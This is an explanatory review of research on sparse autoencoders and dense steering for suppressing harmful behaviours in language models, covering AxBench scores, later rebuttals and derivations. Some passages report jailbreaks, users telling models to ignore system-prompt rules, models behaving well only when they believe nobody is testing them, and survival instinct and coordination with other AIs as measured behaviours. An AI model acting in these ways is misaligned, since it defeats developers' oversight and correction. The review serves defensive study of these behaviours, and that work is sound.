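# Do sparse autoencoders beat simple baselines at removing harmful behaviours from language models?

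## What a sparse autoencoder is and how it can suppress a behaviour

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a large language model as a combination of many units called features. Many features respond to something a person can name, such as a language or a topic. Researchers can also turn a feature up or down while the model runs, which suggests a direct way to stop a harmful behaviour by finding the feature behind it and switching it off. Researchers disagree about whether this beats simpler methods. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark of ways to control model output, ranked SAEs well below plain prompting. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced that they would give fundamental SAE research a lower priority, citing their own negative results and those of others. Defenders of SAEs reply that the critics chose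 the wrong features. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) offers a partial rebuttal of AxBench. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that an SAE improved a defence against jailbreaks, prompts written to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse.

### Activations, layers and features

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, has 26 layers, and the larger Gemma 2 9B has 42. At each layer, the model holds a list of a few thousand numbers for the token, called the token's activation at that layer. Each layer computes an update from the activations below it and adds it to the list. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The model computes its probabilities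 for the next token from the sum after the last layer. Steering means changing an activation at an intermediate layer while the model runs, so that every later layer works from the altered numbers.

Researchers learn little from looking at those numbers one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early work on neural networks studied single neurons and found that one neuron seems to respond to several unrelated kinds of thing. The common explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so each concept gets a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap. Jørgensen and Hansen build on this explanation but note that some researchers contest it.

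An SAE is an attempt to recover the list of directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

Training sets the weights W_enc and the offsets b_enc. The function σ makes most entries zero. In Gemma Scope, the set of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for the Gemma 2 models, σ keeps a value that reaches a learned threshold and replaces anything lower with zero. Other designs keep only a fixed number of the largest values. What survives in z is the strength of each active feature on that token. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

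ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is the fixed direction of one feature, so the reconstruction ĥ is a constant plus a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength. Assogba and colleagues used SAEs with about 65,000 features for the smallest of their four models and about 131,000 for the others.

Training minimises the squared distance between h and ĥ plus the number of active features multiplied by a constant λ. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. The difference h − ĥ is the reconstruction error. Neither the distance nor the feature count measures harm, human concepts or what the model goes on to write. This is why, as *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) notes, features trained for reconstruction need not be causally useful for steering.

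### From a feature to an intervention

To suppress a behaviour, a developer first has to find candidate features, and the easiest way is to search their labels. These are short descriptions that language models have written from examples of the text on which each feature fires. The website Neuronpedia publishes them for Gemma Scope. Jørgensen and Hansen distrusted those labels and made their own from posts on Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their posts. They matched a feature to a tag when it fired on most posts with the tag and few without it. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, dropped features with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches.

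A developer can also choose features by comparing examples. Assogba and colleagues used 2,020 pairs of prompts, each pairing a harmful request with the same request inside a jailbreak text. For each prompt, they averaged every feature's strength over the words of the request, then took the difference within each pair. They discarded features that changed in more than 95% of the pairs, because a change that common probably reflects the jailbreak template. They then used a statistical test, corrected for the tens of thousands of features tested, to select those that changed consistently in one direction, and ranked these by their typical change relative to its spread. Their defence often needed tens or hundreds of features.

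The remaining method is to choose features by their effect on the model's output. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) project a feature's direction onto the model's vocabulary to find the 20 tokens it most promotes. They then run the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", with the feature strongly amplified, and measure whether the highest-ranked of those tokens becomes more likely. This measure, which they call the output score, requires one run of the model per feature and no examples of the behaviour.

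With the features in hand, the developer edits their strengths. Clamping forces a feature to a chosen value on every token, whatever its strength was before, and ablation is clamping to zero. Shifting adds a fixed amount to whatever strength the feature has. The decoder turns the edited list z′ back into an activation, and the developer adds the reconstruction error:

h̃ = W_dec z′ + b_dec + (h − ĥ)

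The error term keeps the rest of the activation intact. If z′ equals z, the result is exactly h. Without the term, the model would run on an imperfect reconstruction of its activations even without an edit, and some of the measured damage would come from the reconstruction. Not all papers include the term. The formula in Arad and colleagues passes on only the edited reconstruction.

### A worked example

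In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, a feature could have the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. Its encoder multiplies the activation by that direction, subtracts 1.4 and sets any result below 1 to zero. On a token with activation (4, 5), the product is 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4. Subtracting 1.4 gives the feature a strength of 5, so it contributes 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) to the activation. The remaining (1, 1) comes from other features, the constant b_dec and the reconstruction error. Ablating the feature subtracts (3, 4) and leaves (1, 1).

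On a second token the activation is (1, 2). The product is 2.2, and subtracting 1.4 leaves 0.8, which is below the threshold. The feature is off, so ablating it changes nothing. If the developer had instead added −3 times the direction, which is (−1.8, −2.4), to every token's activation, the second activation would have become (−0.8, −0.4) even though the feature was off.

| Edit | Activation (4, 5), feature at 5 | Activation (1, 2), feature at 0 |
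|---|---|---|
| Ablate the feature | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Clamp the feature to −3 | (−0.8, −1.4) | (−0.8, −0.4) |
| Add −3 times the direction | (2.2, 2.6) | (−0.8, −0.4) |
| Subtract the whole component along the direction, without an SAE | (0.16, −0.12) | (−0.32, 0.24) |

Only ablation leaves the second token unchanged. Clamping the feature to any value other than zero alters every token, including those where the feature was off. Leaving tokens unchanged helps only if the feature fires in the right places. If the feature is zero on a token that carries the unwanted behaviour, ablation leaves that token unchanged too.

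### When an SAE intervention is the same as adding one vector

A fixed shift turns out to need no SAE at all once the developer has chosen it. Write m for a list with 1 for each chosen feature and 0 for the rest, Δ for the size of each feature's shift, and α for the overall strength. The edited list is z + α(m ⊙ Δ), where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. Put this into the formula above and write out ĥ:

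h̃ = W_dec (z + α(m ⊙ Δ)) + b_dec + h − (W_dec z + b_dec)

The terms in z and b_dec cancel, which leaves

h̃ = h + α W_dec (m ⊙ Δ)

The added part is the same for every token and every prompt, so a developer can compute it once as a single vector and discard the SAE. Assogba and colleagues, who give this derivation, compared adding the vector directly with running the SAE on four models. The results never differed by more than about 0.0015% of the activation's size, and running the SAE took 13 to 29 times as long per token. Their method uses the SAE to choose the direction, but at run time it is dense steering, which means steering along a direction without running an SAE.

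Ablating a feature subtracts its strength times its direction from the activation h, and the strength varies from token to token. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, therefore treat steering by a fixed amount as a fixed edit and ablation as one that depends on the prompt.

An SAE can improve on dense steering by supplying a better direction or by acting only when the feature fires, but both advantages are limited. If Δ is the difference in average feature strength between two sets of examples and the developer keeps all the features, the added vector is the difference between the two average reconstructions. This equals the ordinary difference-in-means vector, the most common kind of dense steering, minus whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. Any improvement in direction must therefore come from leaving features out. Dense steering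 can also be selective, because a developer can switch the vector on and off with a simple classifier applied to the activation.

### What an SAE has to beat

Prompting is the easiest baseline to apply because it needs no access to the model's internals. Assogba and colleagues tested a version that puts a few sentences before the user's text, telling the model to be responsible and to produce nothing harmful. Jørgensen and Hansen say the comparison can seem unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions, but they grant that it matters for most practical uses. Someone who has to keep a chatbot from insulting customers, for example, has no reason to rule out prompting because the model was trained to respond to it.

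Fine-tuning trains the model further, which changes its weights. It is often done with LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the weights and leaves the original weights fixed. Two of the fine-tuning defences in the comparison by Assogba and colleagues also work on activations. Circuit Breakers trains the model until its activations on harmful content point in a different direction from the original ones. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. Fine-tuning needs suitable training data and computing time, but it adds little or no computation when the model is run afterwards.

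Dense steering is the closest comparison. It usually averages the activations on examples with the behaviour, subtracts the average on examples without it, and adds or subtracts the resulting vector while the model runs. It uses the same kind of access as an SAE and often the same examples, so comparing the two isolates what the SAE contributes. Using an SAE also requires one trained for the model and layer in question. Assogba and colleagues could use only one layer of Qwen 2.5 7B, one of their four models, because no other layer had a public SAE.

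The methods also differ in whether they suppress a behaviour or could remove it. Suppression means the behaviour stops appearing while an edit is running, whereas removal takes the ability or tendency out of the model itself. An SAE intervention or a dense steering vector can only suppress, because it leaves the model's weights unchanged. If those weights are public, anyone who downloads them can leave the edit out. Writing a steering vector permanently into the weights, as a constant that one layer always adds, would still be suppression, because subtracting the constant restores the original model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and could in principle remove a behaviour, but the change alone doesn't prove removal. A fine-tuned model may have learned only to withhold what it still knows, so researchers test for removal by trying to bring the behaviour back.

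### Reasons to expect an advantage

The main argument for SAEs is based on superposition. Assogba and colleagues argue that if every dimension of an activation mixes many concepts, an edit aimed at one behaviour will disturb others. A difference-in-means vector has a related weakness, because it includes everything that differed between the two sets of examples. If the harmful prompts were also longer and ruder than the harmless ones, the vector includes length and rudeness, and subtracting it changes how the model handles both. An SAE breaks the same difference into a list of features. In principle, a researcher can discard the features for length and rudeness and use only the rest for the edit, which would cause fewer side effects.

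Training an SAE also requires no labels. Its list of features may include one for a behaviour that nobody has collected examples of, and the same list serves for every behaviour a developer later worries about. However, developers lose much of this advantage when they choose features. Assogba and colleagues needed 2,020 pairs of prompts to choose theirs, and Jørgensen and Hansen needed tagged posts. A developer with data like that could compute a dense vector from it instead. Selecting features by output score requires no examples, as long as the behaviour shows up in particular words.

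### Reasons to doubt it

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation loses some information, which may be important. Smith and colleagues tested this by trying to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They trained linear probes, which are classifiers that take a weighted sum of an activation's numbers, and tested them on new datasets and on jailbreaks absent from the training data. Probes on the full activations were almost perfect, but probes on the SAE's reconstructions were significantly worse, which suggests that the SAE had discarded relevant information. A probe limited to one SAE feature couldn't fit even its training data. A probe with about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse on the new prompts than the probe on full activations. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

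Sam Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, disputed what this shows. He argued that even if an SAE broke activations into human concepts perfectly, a classifier limited to a few features might still generalise no better than an ordinary probe. His objection applies to the probes with one feature or 20, but not to the probes on the reconstruction, since a perfect SAE would have lost no information there. Suppression is a different task from detection, and adding the reconstruction error back protects the model from the loss. But the edit can change only what the features capture, so if part of the model's representation of harmful intent is in the error term, that part stays unchanged. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, also tested detection in difficult settings where they had expected SAEs to help, and found no consistent gain over baselines.

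A second problem is that one concept can be spread over several features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several steering methods and tasks, the features with the highest statistical scores were consistently not the best ones to use. Features whose directions were close to that of a probe for the concept tended to steer about equally well, including some that the ranking would have missed. A developer who ablates only one of a concept's features may therefore leave the others active, but each additional feature ablated could cause another side effect. Smith and colleagues describe a related defect, feature absorption, in which a general feature stays at zero in cases where a more specific one fires. An edit that acts only when the general feature fires will miss those cases.

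A feature that detects a concept does not necessarily give control over it. Arad and colleagues illustrate this with two features from Gemma 2. The first, at layer 8, activates on the word "primary". Amplifying it moderately changed a sentence about a woman in the distance into one about a teacher, and amplifying it further made the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word were "primary". The second, at layer 22, makes the model more likely to output "hair" but does not activate on that word in the input. At the right strength, it produced fluent sentences about a girl's hair. The researchers sampled 100 features from every layer of the 2B and 9B models and scored them on how well they track input and how well they drive output. Features rarely scored high on both. Those in the lower half of the layers mostly track input, while those in the top third mostly drive output. Discarding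 features with low output scores roughly doubled the number of intended words per generated text, from 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4.

Those experiments turned features up to make words appear, which is the reverse of suppression, and both scores depend on single tokens. They are therefore weaker evidence about a middle-layer feature that acts through other features, or about a behaviour such as deceit that has no vocabulary of its own. Guo and colleagues measured ablation directly. They gave Gemma 2 9B the phrase "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which it completed with "Turkish" with probability 0.349. Ablating the top feature in a statistical ranking barely changed that probability. Ablating the 23rd feature, a smaller edit, raised it to 0.403, the opposite of what a developer trying to suppress the answer would want. The researchers picked this example afterwards as an illustration,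 but the pattern held across four pairs of models and SAEs. Where ablating a feature had any effect, predictions from a linear probe got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases. Predictions from the model's own gradients, which measure how the output responds to a small change in the activation, got it right in 91–97%.

Guo and colleagues also prove a general result that explains why a better statistical ranking would not be enough. Ordinary prompts only show how the output changes along directions in which activations naturally vary. An edit can push the activation in a direction outside that range, and two models could agree on every observed prompt yet respond to the push in opposite ways. So a developer has to measure the edit's effect, either with gradients or by trying it. Side effects are similarly hard to predict, and researchers usually discover them only after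 steering. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) examines whether easily computed statistics, such as how often a feature fires together with others, can predict them.

### Where the data runs out

Marks (2025), in *Principles for Picking Practical Interpretability Projects*, argues that researchers have mostly tried these tools on the wrong problems. He defines interpretability as any technique that relies on human understanding of a model's internal computation. Ordinary machine learning is very good at turning examples and feedback into behaviour, so his slogan is "If you can behaviorally observe the problem, you can fix the problem." When a bad behaviour is easy to provoke and recognise, he expects the best ordinary training methods to work better than interpretability. He gives jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear)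 as examples.

Marks expects interpretability to help most when no available data isolates the unwanted concept. In one of his examples, every chest X-ray with pneumonia comes from hospital A and every one without it comes from hospital B. A classifier trained on these X-rays to detect pneumonia may learn to tell the hospitals apart instead, and nothing in the data will correct it. A difference-in-means vector would have the same flaw, because pneumonia and hospital A always occur together in the examples. Someone who could inspect the classifier's features might find the ones for the hospital and ablate them. Marks and his colleagues did something similar with gender in a classifier of professions, using a method they named SHIFT, although he acknowledges that deleting gendered words worked about as well there.

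Under the DeepMind post, where Marks made the same case, another commenter doubted that the situation would arise in practice. Interpretability takes a lot of work, the commenter argued, and a team that put as much work into creating the missing data could probably create it. In the X-ray case, that might mean moving sick patients between hospitals, which is expensive but possible. Marks concedes much of this, writing that outside research, people should probably try to get better data before turning to interpretability. The commenter's objection is convincing for toxic text or answers to dangerous requests, where examples are plentiful. It is weaker for a model that behaves well until it is certain that nobody is testing it, because any test a developer can write may contain some sign that it is a test. It is also weaker for a model that reports its user's beliefs instead of its own conclusions,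 because the developer can collect cases where the two differ but cannot tell which of them the answer reflects.

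## Benchmarks of general steering

It makes sense to ask how well SAE features steer a model at all before asking whether they can suppress a particular harm. Most of the argument about general steering concerns one benchmark, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It compared prompting, fine-tuning, dense steering and SAEs on making a model bring a given concept into its answers, whatever the user had asked. The tests used the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers per model, with 500 concepts per layer. A typical concept is "terms related to apple trees".

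The concepts are labels of Gemma Scope features, so each has an SAE feature that supposedly represents it. Methods that learn from examples received 144 answers per concept, half with the concept and half without it. For the prompting baseline, a second language model wrote an instruction telling Gemma to work the concept into its reply, and this instruction came before the user's request.

### How the scoring works

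For each concept, the researchers drew 10 requests from AlpacaEval, a set of about 800 everyday instructions for chatbots. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept, whether it did what the user asked, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

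If any rating is zero, the score is zero. Jørgensen and Hansen published two examples from their own run of the benchmark. With an "alcohol" feature turned up, Gemma correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about excessive drinking. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 2 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 3 / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5. With a "China" feature turned up, the model answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama with a guide to Beijing. The judge gave it 2 for concept, 0 for instruction and 1 for fluency, so it scored 0 rather than the 1 that an ordinary average would give.

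An unsteered model would typically score 0 for the concept and 2 on each of the other two measures, so an ordinary average would give it 1.33 even though the concept is missing from its answer. The harmonic mean gives it zero, and also gives zero to a method that wrecks the answer. A method therefore earns points only when it changes the answer and leaves it usable.

The rule also makes the averages easier to interpret, because an answer can only score 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. A method that averages 0.165 must have scored zero on at least five answers in six, since every nonzero score is at least 1.

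### The results

On average across the two models and four layers, SAEs scored near the bottom. Only a few kinds of dense direction, not shown in the table, scored lower. The last two columns give the scores for the 9B model, which later papers used for comparison.

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (fine-tuning that learns a small edit to activations) | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
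| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction, trained on the examples) | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE feature, chosen with the labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 |

Prompting's lead comes from the larger model. On the 2B model, prompting scored 0.698 and 0.731 on the two sets of concepts, about the same as LoReFT's 0.701 and 0.722. On the 9B model, it was ahead by about 0.3. The larger model presumably follows instructions better, which helps prompting but not steering vectors.

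Difference-in-means did only a little better than the SAE, and at layer 31 of the 9B model the two were almost level. Both scored far below the methods that trained an edit to produce the desired answers. One of these, ReFT-r1, scored more than twice as high as difference-in-means, although it also adds a single direction to the activations. So *AxBench* is strong evidence that training an edit on examples of the target output improves steering, but weaker evidence that an SAE's directions are much worse than other directions that weren't trained for steering.

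### Detecting a concept and controlling it

The SAE may have done poorly because its labels are bad. If a feature labelled "apple trees" really responds to orchards, or to the word "tree", turning it up cannot produce apple trees. *AxBench* acknowledges that the labels are weak and tests this explanation with a second version of the SAE method. This version ignores the labels and uses the training examples to find, for each concept, the feature that best separates text containing the concept from text without it.

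AxBench measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random example with the concept a higher score than a random example without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Choosing features with labelled data raised the SAE's AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so poor feature labels had caused much of its trouble with detection. The average steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

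A developer who finds a feature that fires reliably on toxic text therefore cannot assume that the same feature controls toxic output. The result fits the finding of Arad and colleagues that few features both track input and drive output well. A search for the best detector tends to return features that track input, so the SAE may also contain an untested feature that would have steered well.

Dense directions show a similar gap between detection and steering. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, computed directions for three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each as both a detector and a steering vector. For deception and awareness of high stakes, logistic regression gave the better detector and difference-in-means the better steering vector. The reverse was true for sycophancy, which the researchers attribute partly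 to the data. The best layer for steering was also sometimes well before the best layer for detection. The gap is therefore a general problem with directions in activation space, including those from SAEs.

### Choosing features by their effect

Arad and colleagues argued that *AxBench* had chosen its SAE features badly, and they reran the 9B part of the benchmark. They gave each feature an output score, which measures how strongly it drives the output, and dropped features that scored below a threshold. With the strictest threshold, the SAE's benchmark score rose from the original 0.191 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.140 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe this as a nearly threefold improvement that makes SAEs comparable with supervised methods.

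Filtering accounts for only part of that improvement. When they ran the SAE method with all its features, it already scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, higher than in the original paper. At layer 31, this unexplained difference makes up three quarters of the total rise. They suggest two causes: they had to draw their own sample of requests because the original was never released, and the judge model may be unstable. Either could also have shifted the other methods' scores, but they took those from the original paper without rerunning the methods. Within their own experiment, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31.

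The comparison with other methods also favours the filtered SAE. Each concept in this benchmark is tied to one feature, so dropping a feature also drops its concept. The filtered SAE is therefore scored only on the concepts it can express, while LoRA and prompting are scored on all of them, including any that are hard for every method. Even so, the SAE scored below LoRA at both layers and got about half the score of prompting or less, though it beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31.

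A filter like this helps developers find which of an SAE's features work as controls, but it is less useful when they need to control one specific behaviour. If the feature for that behaviour fails the test, they still need another way to control the behaviour.

Results for dense steering on the same data have since improved. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu et al., 2025), a follow-up with several of the same researchers, trained a single steering vector for each concept on pairs of answers with and without the concept. Training makes the answer with the concept more likely when the vector is added, and the ordinary answer more likely when the component of the model's activations along the vector is removed. On the full 9B concept sets, these vectors scored 0.892 at layer 20 and 0.624 at layer 31, well above the filtered SAE. They need 72 pairs of answers per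 concept, whereas an SAE feature needs none once someone has found it.

### The 2026 rebuttal

Jørgensen and Hansen focused on the feature labels instead. They matched features of the 9B model to Stack Exchange tags, such as "baseball" or "dinosaur", and ran the steering test on those features with the tags as the concepts. On several of the 11 forums they used, the SAE scored about as well as the LoRA result in *AxBench*. It stayed below prompting. Their title says that SAEs "can" outperform simple baselines, and among the published reference scores, the SAE did outperform difference-in-means.

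The comparison with LoRA is indirect because the two methods were tested on different concepts. The SAE was tested on tags from popular forums, which are short and familiar, while LoRA was tested on Neuronpedia labels, which are often long and vague. The researchers reran prompting on the new concepts, and it also scored clearly higher. They suggest that the model understands simpler labels better. LoRA might have improved too, but they did not train it on the new concepts. Their results show only that an SAE on easy concepts can match LoRA on harder ones.

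Selection and tuning also help their result, but only to a limited extent. They kept only features that passed a threshold on the output score of Arad and colleagues, so the features in the test set had already been screened for steering ability. Removing this filter lowered performance only modestly. They also tuned the pipeline by looking at how well the selected features steered. They did all the tuning on seven forums at layer 32, and the results held up on four other forums and at layer 17, which they had not used for tuning.

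To separate the effect of better features from that of better labels, the researchers restored the original Neuronpedia labels to the features their pipeline had selected and compared them with randomly chosen features. The selected features still steered better, even without the output-score filter. Matching features to human tags therefore seems to pick out features with more influence on the output. This is in tension with the earlier result that choosing features with labelled data did not help steering. However, the pipeline searches over many tags and keeps only the best matches, while *AxBench* had to find a feature for every concept on its list.

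The two papers also disagree about how the original study chose steering strengths. Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features, whereas they chose a strength for each feature. *AxBench* says the strength was chosen separately for each method and each concept. The researchers tried a range of strengths on five of the 10 requests, kept the best, and scored it on the other five. Wu and colleagues describe the same procedure. The rebuttal appears to be wrong on this point.

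Jørgensen and Hansen still used more data to choose each strength. They tried 20 strengths on 20 requests per feature and cross-validated, so each choice rested on about 15 requests instead of five. But this does not explain their higher scores, because when they applied the same procedure to 100 random features with Neuronpedia labels, the results were largely consistent with the low scores in the original paper.

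In Jørgensen and Hansen's results, SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the concept rating, so most of the remaining gap comes from lower fluency and from failing to do what the user asked. They call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less suitable for production than for research. They also report that they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the public Llama Scope SAEs, so their success is limited to Gemma 2 9B.

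They also make the fair complaint that the judge can be too literal. When a "Spain" feature was turned up, one answer put a Spanish comment and "Hola mundo" into some code, and the judge gave it a concept rating of 0. A small trial with Danish students found that people rated some outputs more generously than the model did, but it found no clear bias towards any method. For suppression, an overly literal judge would overstate success, because it would miss indirect traces of a concept.

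### One concept in detail

Averages over hundreds of concepts can hide a badly tuned method. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) tuned the whole method for a single concept. The work was inspired by Golden Gate Claude, a May 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until Claude brought the bridge into nearly every conversation. Louapre tried the same with the Eiffel Tower in Llama 3.1 8B, using a layer 15 feature that activates on mentions of the tower.

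The useful range of strengths was narrow. The model behaved normally below a strength of 5. Between 5 and 10, it began to mention the tower but became less fluent, and above 10 it produced strings of repeated letters. The best value, 8.5, was about half the typical size of an activation at that layer. The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and wrote gibberish at 11. Steering had no obvious effect at 8 when the prompt asked for business ideas, but the model mentioned the tower at 11.

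On 400 requests, steering at the best fixed strength scored 0.44, while a plain instruction to mention the Eiffel Tower scored 1.67. The steered model averaged 1.03 for concept, 1.35 for instruction and 0.78 for fluency. The harmonic mean of these averages is about 1.0, but the actual score is much lower because some answers ignored the tower, others mentioned it incoherently, and both kinds scored zero.

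Louapre then found that clamping the feature to a fixed value put the concept into more answers than adding a fixed amount did, with no further loss of fluency. *AxBench* had found the opposite for Gemma. A lower sampling temperature and a penalty on repeated words made the text more fluent. Steering eight Eiffel Tower features across four layers was only marginally better than steering one, perhaps because the features were redundant. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* proposes combining related features to improve steering, but this would have helped little for this concept.

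Prompting still worked better after all these adjustments. The experiment shows that even a clean, correctly labelled feature can be hard to use, so poor labels are not the only problem. But it covers one concept in one model, so it doesn't establish how often careful tuning would fix a feature that steers poorly. Some of the difficulty may also be specific to adding a concept, because ablating a feature doesn't require a search for the right strength.

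### Whether interpretable features steer better

People choose SAEs over other sources of directions because they can read the features. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with more readable features are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each feature, then use the description to predict which new texts would activate it. They measured steering with the *AxBench* procedure on 100 concepts per SAE.

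Kendall's coefficient, which compares the two rankings across every pair of SAEs, was 0.298. It would be 1 if the more interpretable SAE in each pair always steered better and 0 if it did so half the time, so 0.298 means that it steered better in roughly 65% of pairs. The correlation was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, at 0.54, and disappeared among those with the most active features.

*AxBench* used the SAEs that had labels on Neuronpedia. These had fairly many active features, so sparser SAEs might have done better. Jørgensen and Hansen mainly used SAEs with only about 10 active features per token, but they also tried denser ones and found little difference in steering.

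Wang and colleagues also propose a new way of choosing features. They amplify a feature and measure how much the model's confidence in its most likely next token changes, in either direction. Features that cause large changes are candidates for steering. On Gemma 2 9B, the average steering score was 0.142 without selection, 0.255 with the output score and 0.289 with the new measure. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the corresponding scores were 0.171, 0.292 and 0.399. However, the output score did better than the new measure for two of the five SAE designs on the 9B model. The procedure also tries several groups of features and keeps the group that steers best, which inflates the result somewhat.

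Among the features selected this way, interpretability no longer predicted steering. The coefficient fell to 0.08, too close to zero to distinguish from chance. Choosing the most readable features, or the most readable SAE, therefore does little to help a developer find features that steer well. Readable features may still help with other tasks, such as spotting that a pneumonia classifier has learned to recognise hospitals instead.

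The low score for SAE features picked by label has held up with different SAEs and different concepts. The unselected score of 0.142 for the 9B model is close to the SAE scores in the original benchmark, as were the scores for Jørgensen and Hansen's random features. Only Arad and colleagues reported higher scores without filtering. The replies have also established that selecting features by their effect can roughly double the score.

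### Adding a concept and suppressing one

All these experiments amplify a concept, whereas stopping a harmful behaviour requires suppressing one. Amplifying a feature can add a concept even if the model normally produces that concept by some other route. Ablating a feature suppresses a concept only if the model needs that feature to produce it, which it doesn't if the concept is spread over several features or lies partly in the reconstruction error.

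Good detection could also matter more for suppressing a concept than for adding one. Ablation acts only on tokens where the feature fires, so a feature that detects a concept with an AUROC of 0.917 might suppress it better than its score for adding the concept suggests. Suppression may also harm fluency less. Making a model mention apple trees when answering a tax question pushes it into a state it would rarely reach by itself, while removing apple trees from a gardening answer need not. A low score on *AxBench* is therefore a reason to doubt that SAEs suppress concepts well, but it does not show that they fail to. The benchmark also mostly tests harmless topics rather than behaviours such as deceiving the user.

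Wu and colleagues tested suppressing the same concepts, though without an SAE. They applied vectors trained on the benchmark's examples, but with a negative sign. A language model rewrote the test requests to draw out the concept, and the researchers replaced the concept rating with 2 minus that rating, so that an answer free of the concept got full marks. The prompting baseline was an instruction to avoid the concept.

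Prompting scored highest on every model. On Gemma 2, it scored between 1.396 and 1.447, while the vectors scored between 0.834 and 1.211. On the larger and newer Gemma 3 27B, prompting scored 1.258 and the best vector scored 1.031. The researchers give no score for a model without any intervention, so we can use these scores to compare methods but not to measure how much of the concept each one removed.

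Some methods ranked differently at adding concepts than at suppressing them. At layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, the new vectors scored higher than prompting at adding concepts (0.756 to 0.698) but lower at suppressing them (1.205 to 1.397). At layer 20 of the 9B model, the new training method produced better vectors than ordinary training for adding concepts, but slightly worse ones for suppressing them. Success at adding a concept therefore does not reliably predict success at suppressing it, even for the same vector.

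The result also changed when users tried to override the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers used 20 rules like those in system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, and had users tell the model to ignore them. With the rule placed before the user's text, prompting fell to 0.427 on Gemma 3 12B and 0.275 on the 27B model, while the new vectors scored 0.870 and 0.734. Larger models were more likely to follow the user's attack, just as they had been more likely to follow the developer's prompt. On the two Gemma 2 models, the new vectors beat this form of prompting at one of the two layers tested and lost at the other. Steering may therefore have an advantage over prompting where users are hostile, but in this experiment the advantage came from dense vectors.

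*High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues, 2026) directly compares steering with an SAE to dense steering for reducing behaviours. Their method multiplies an activation by a large random matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, adds a difference-in-means vector in that wider space, and maps the result back. Most of their experiments involve only dense methods, but one includes Sparse Activation Steering, which computes its steering vector from SAE features.

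That experiment used Gemma 2 9B and 50 multiple-choice questions for each of six behaviours. The researchers measured the average probability the model gave to the answer showing the behaviour. They tried two negative strengths and reported the lower result.

| Behaviour | No steering | Difference-in-means | SAE method | Random projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
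| Accepting correction | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Hallucination | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Survival instinct | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Sycophancy | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.27 |

The SAE method beat difference-in-means on one behaviour, by 0.01, and lost on the other five. The random projection did best on all six, although its wider space contains no learned features. If steering in a larger space helps, that space evidently doesn't have to come from an SAE.

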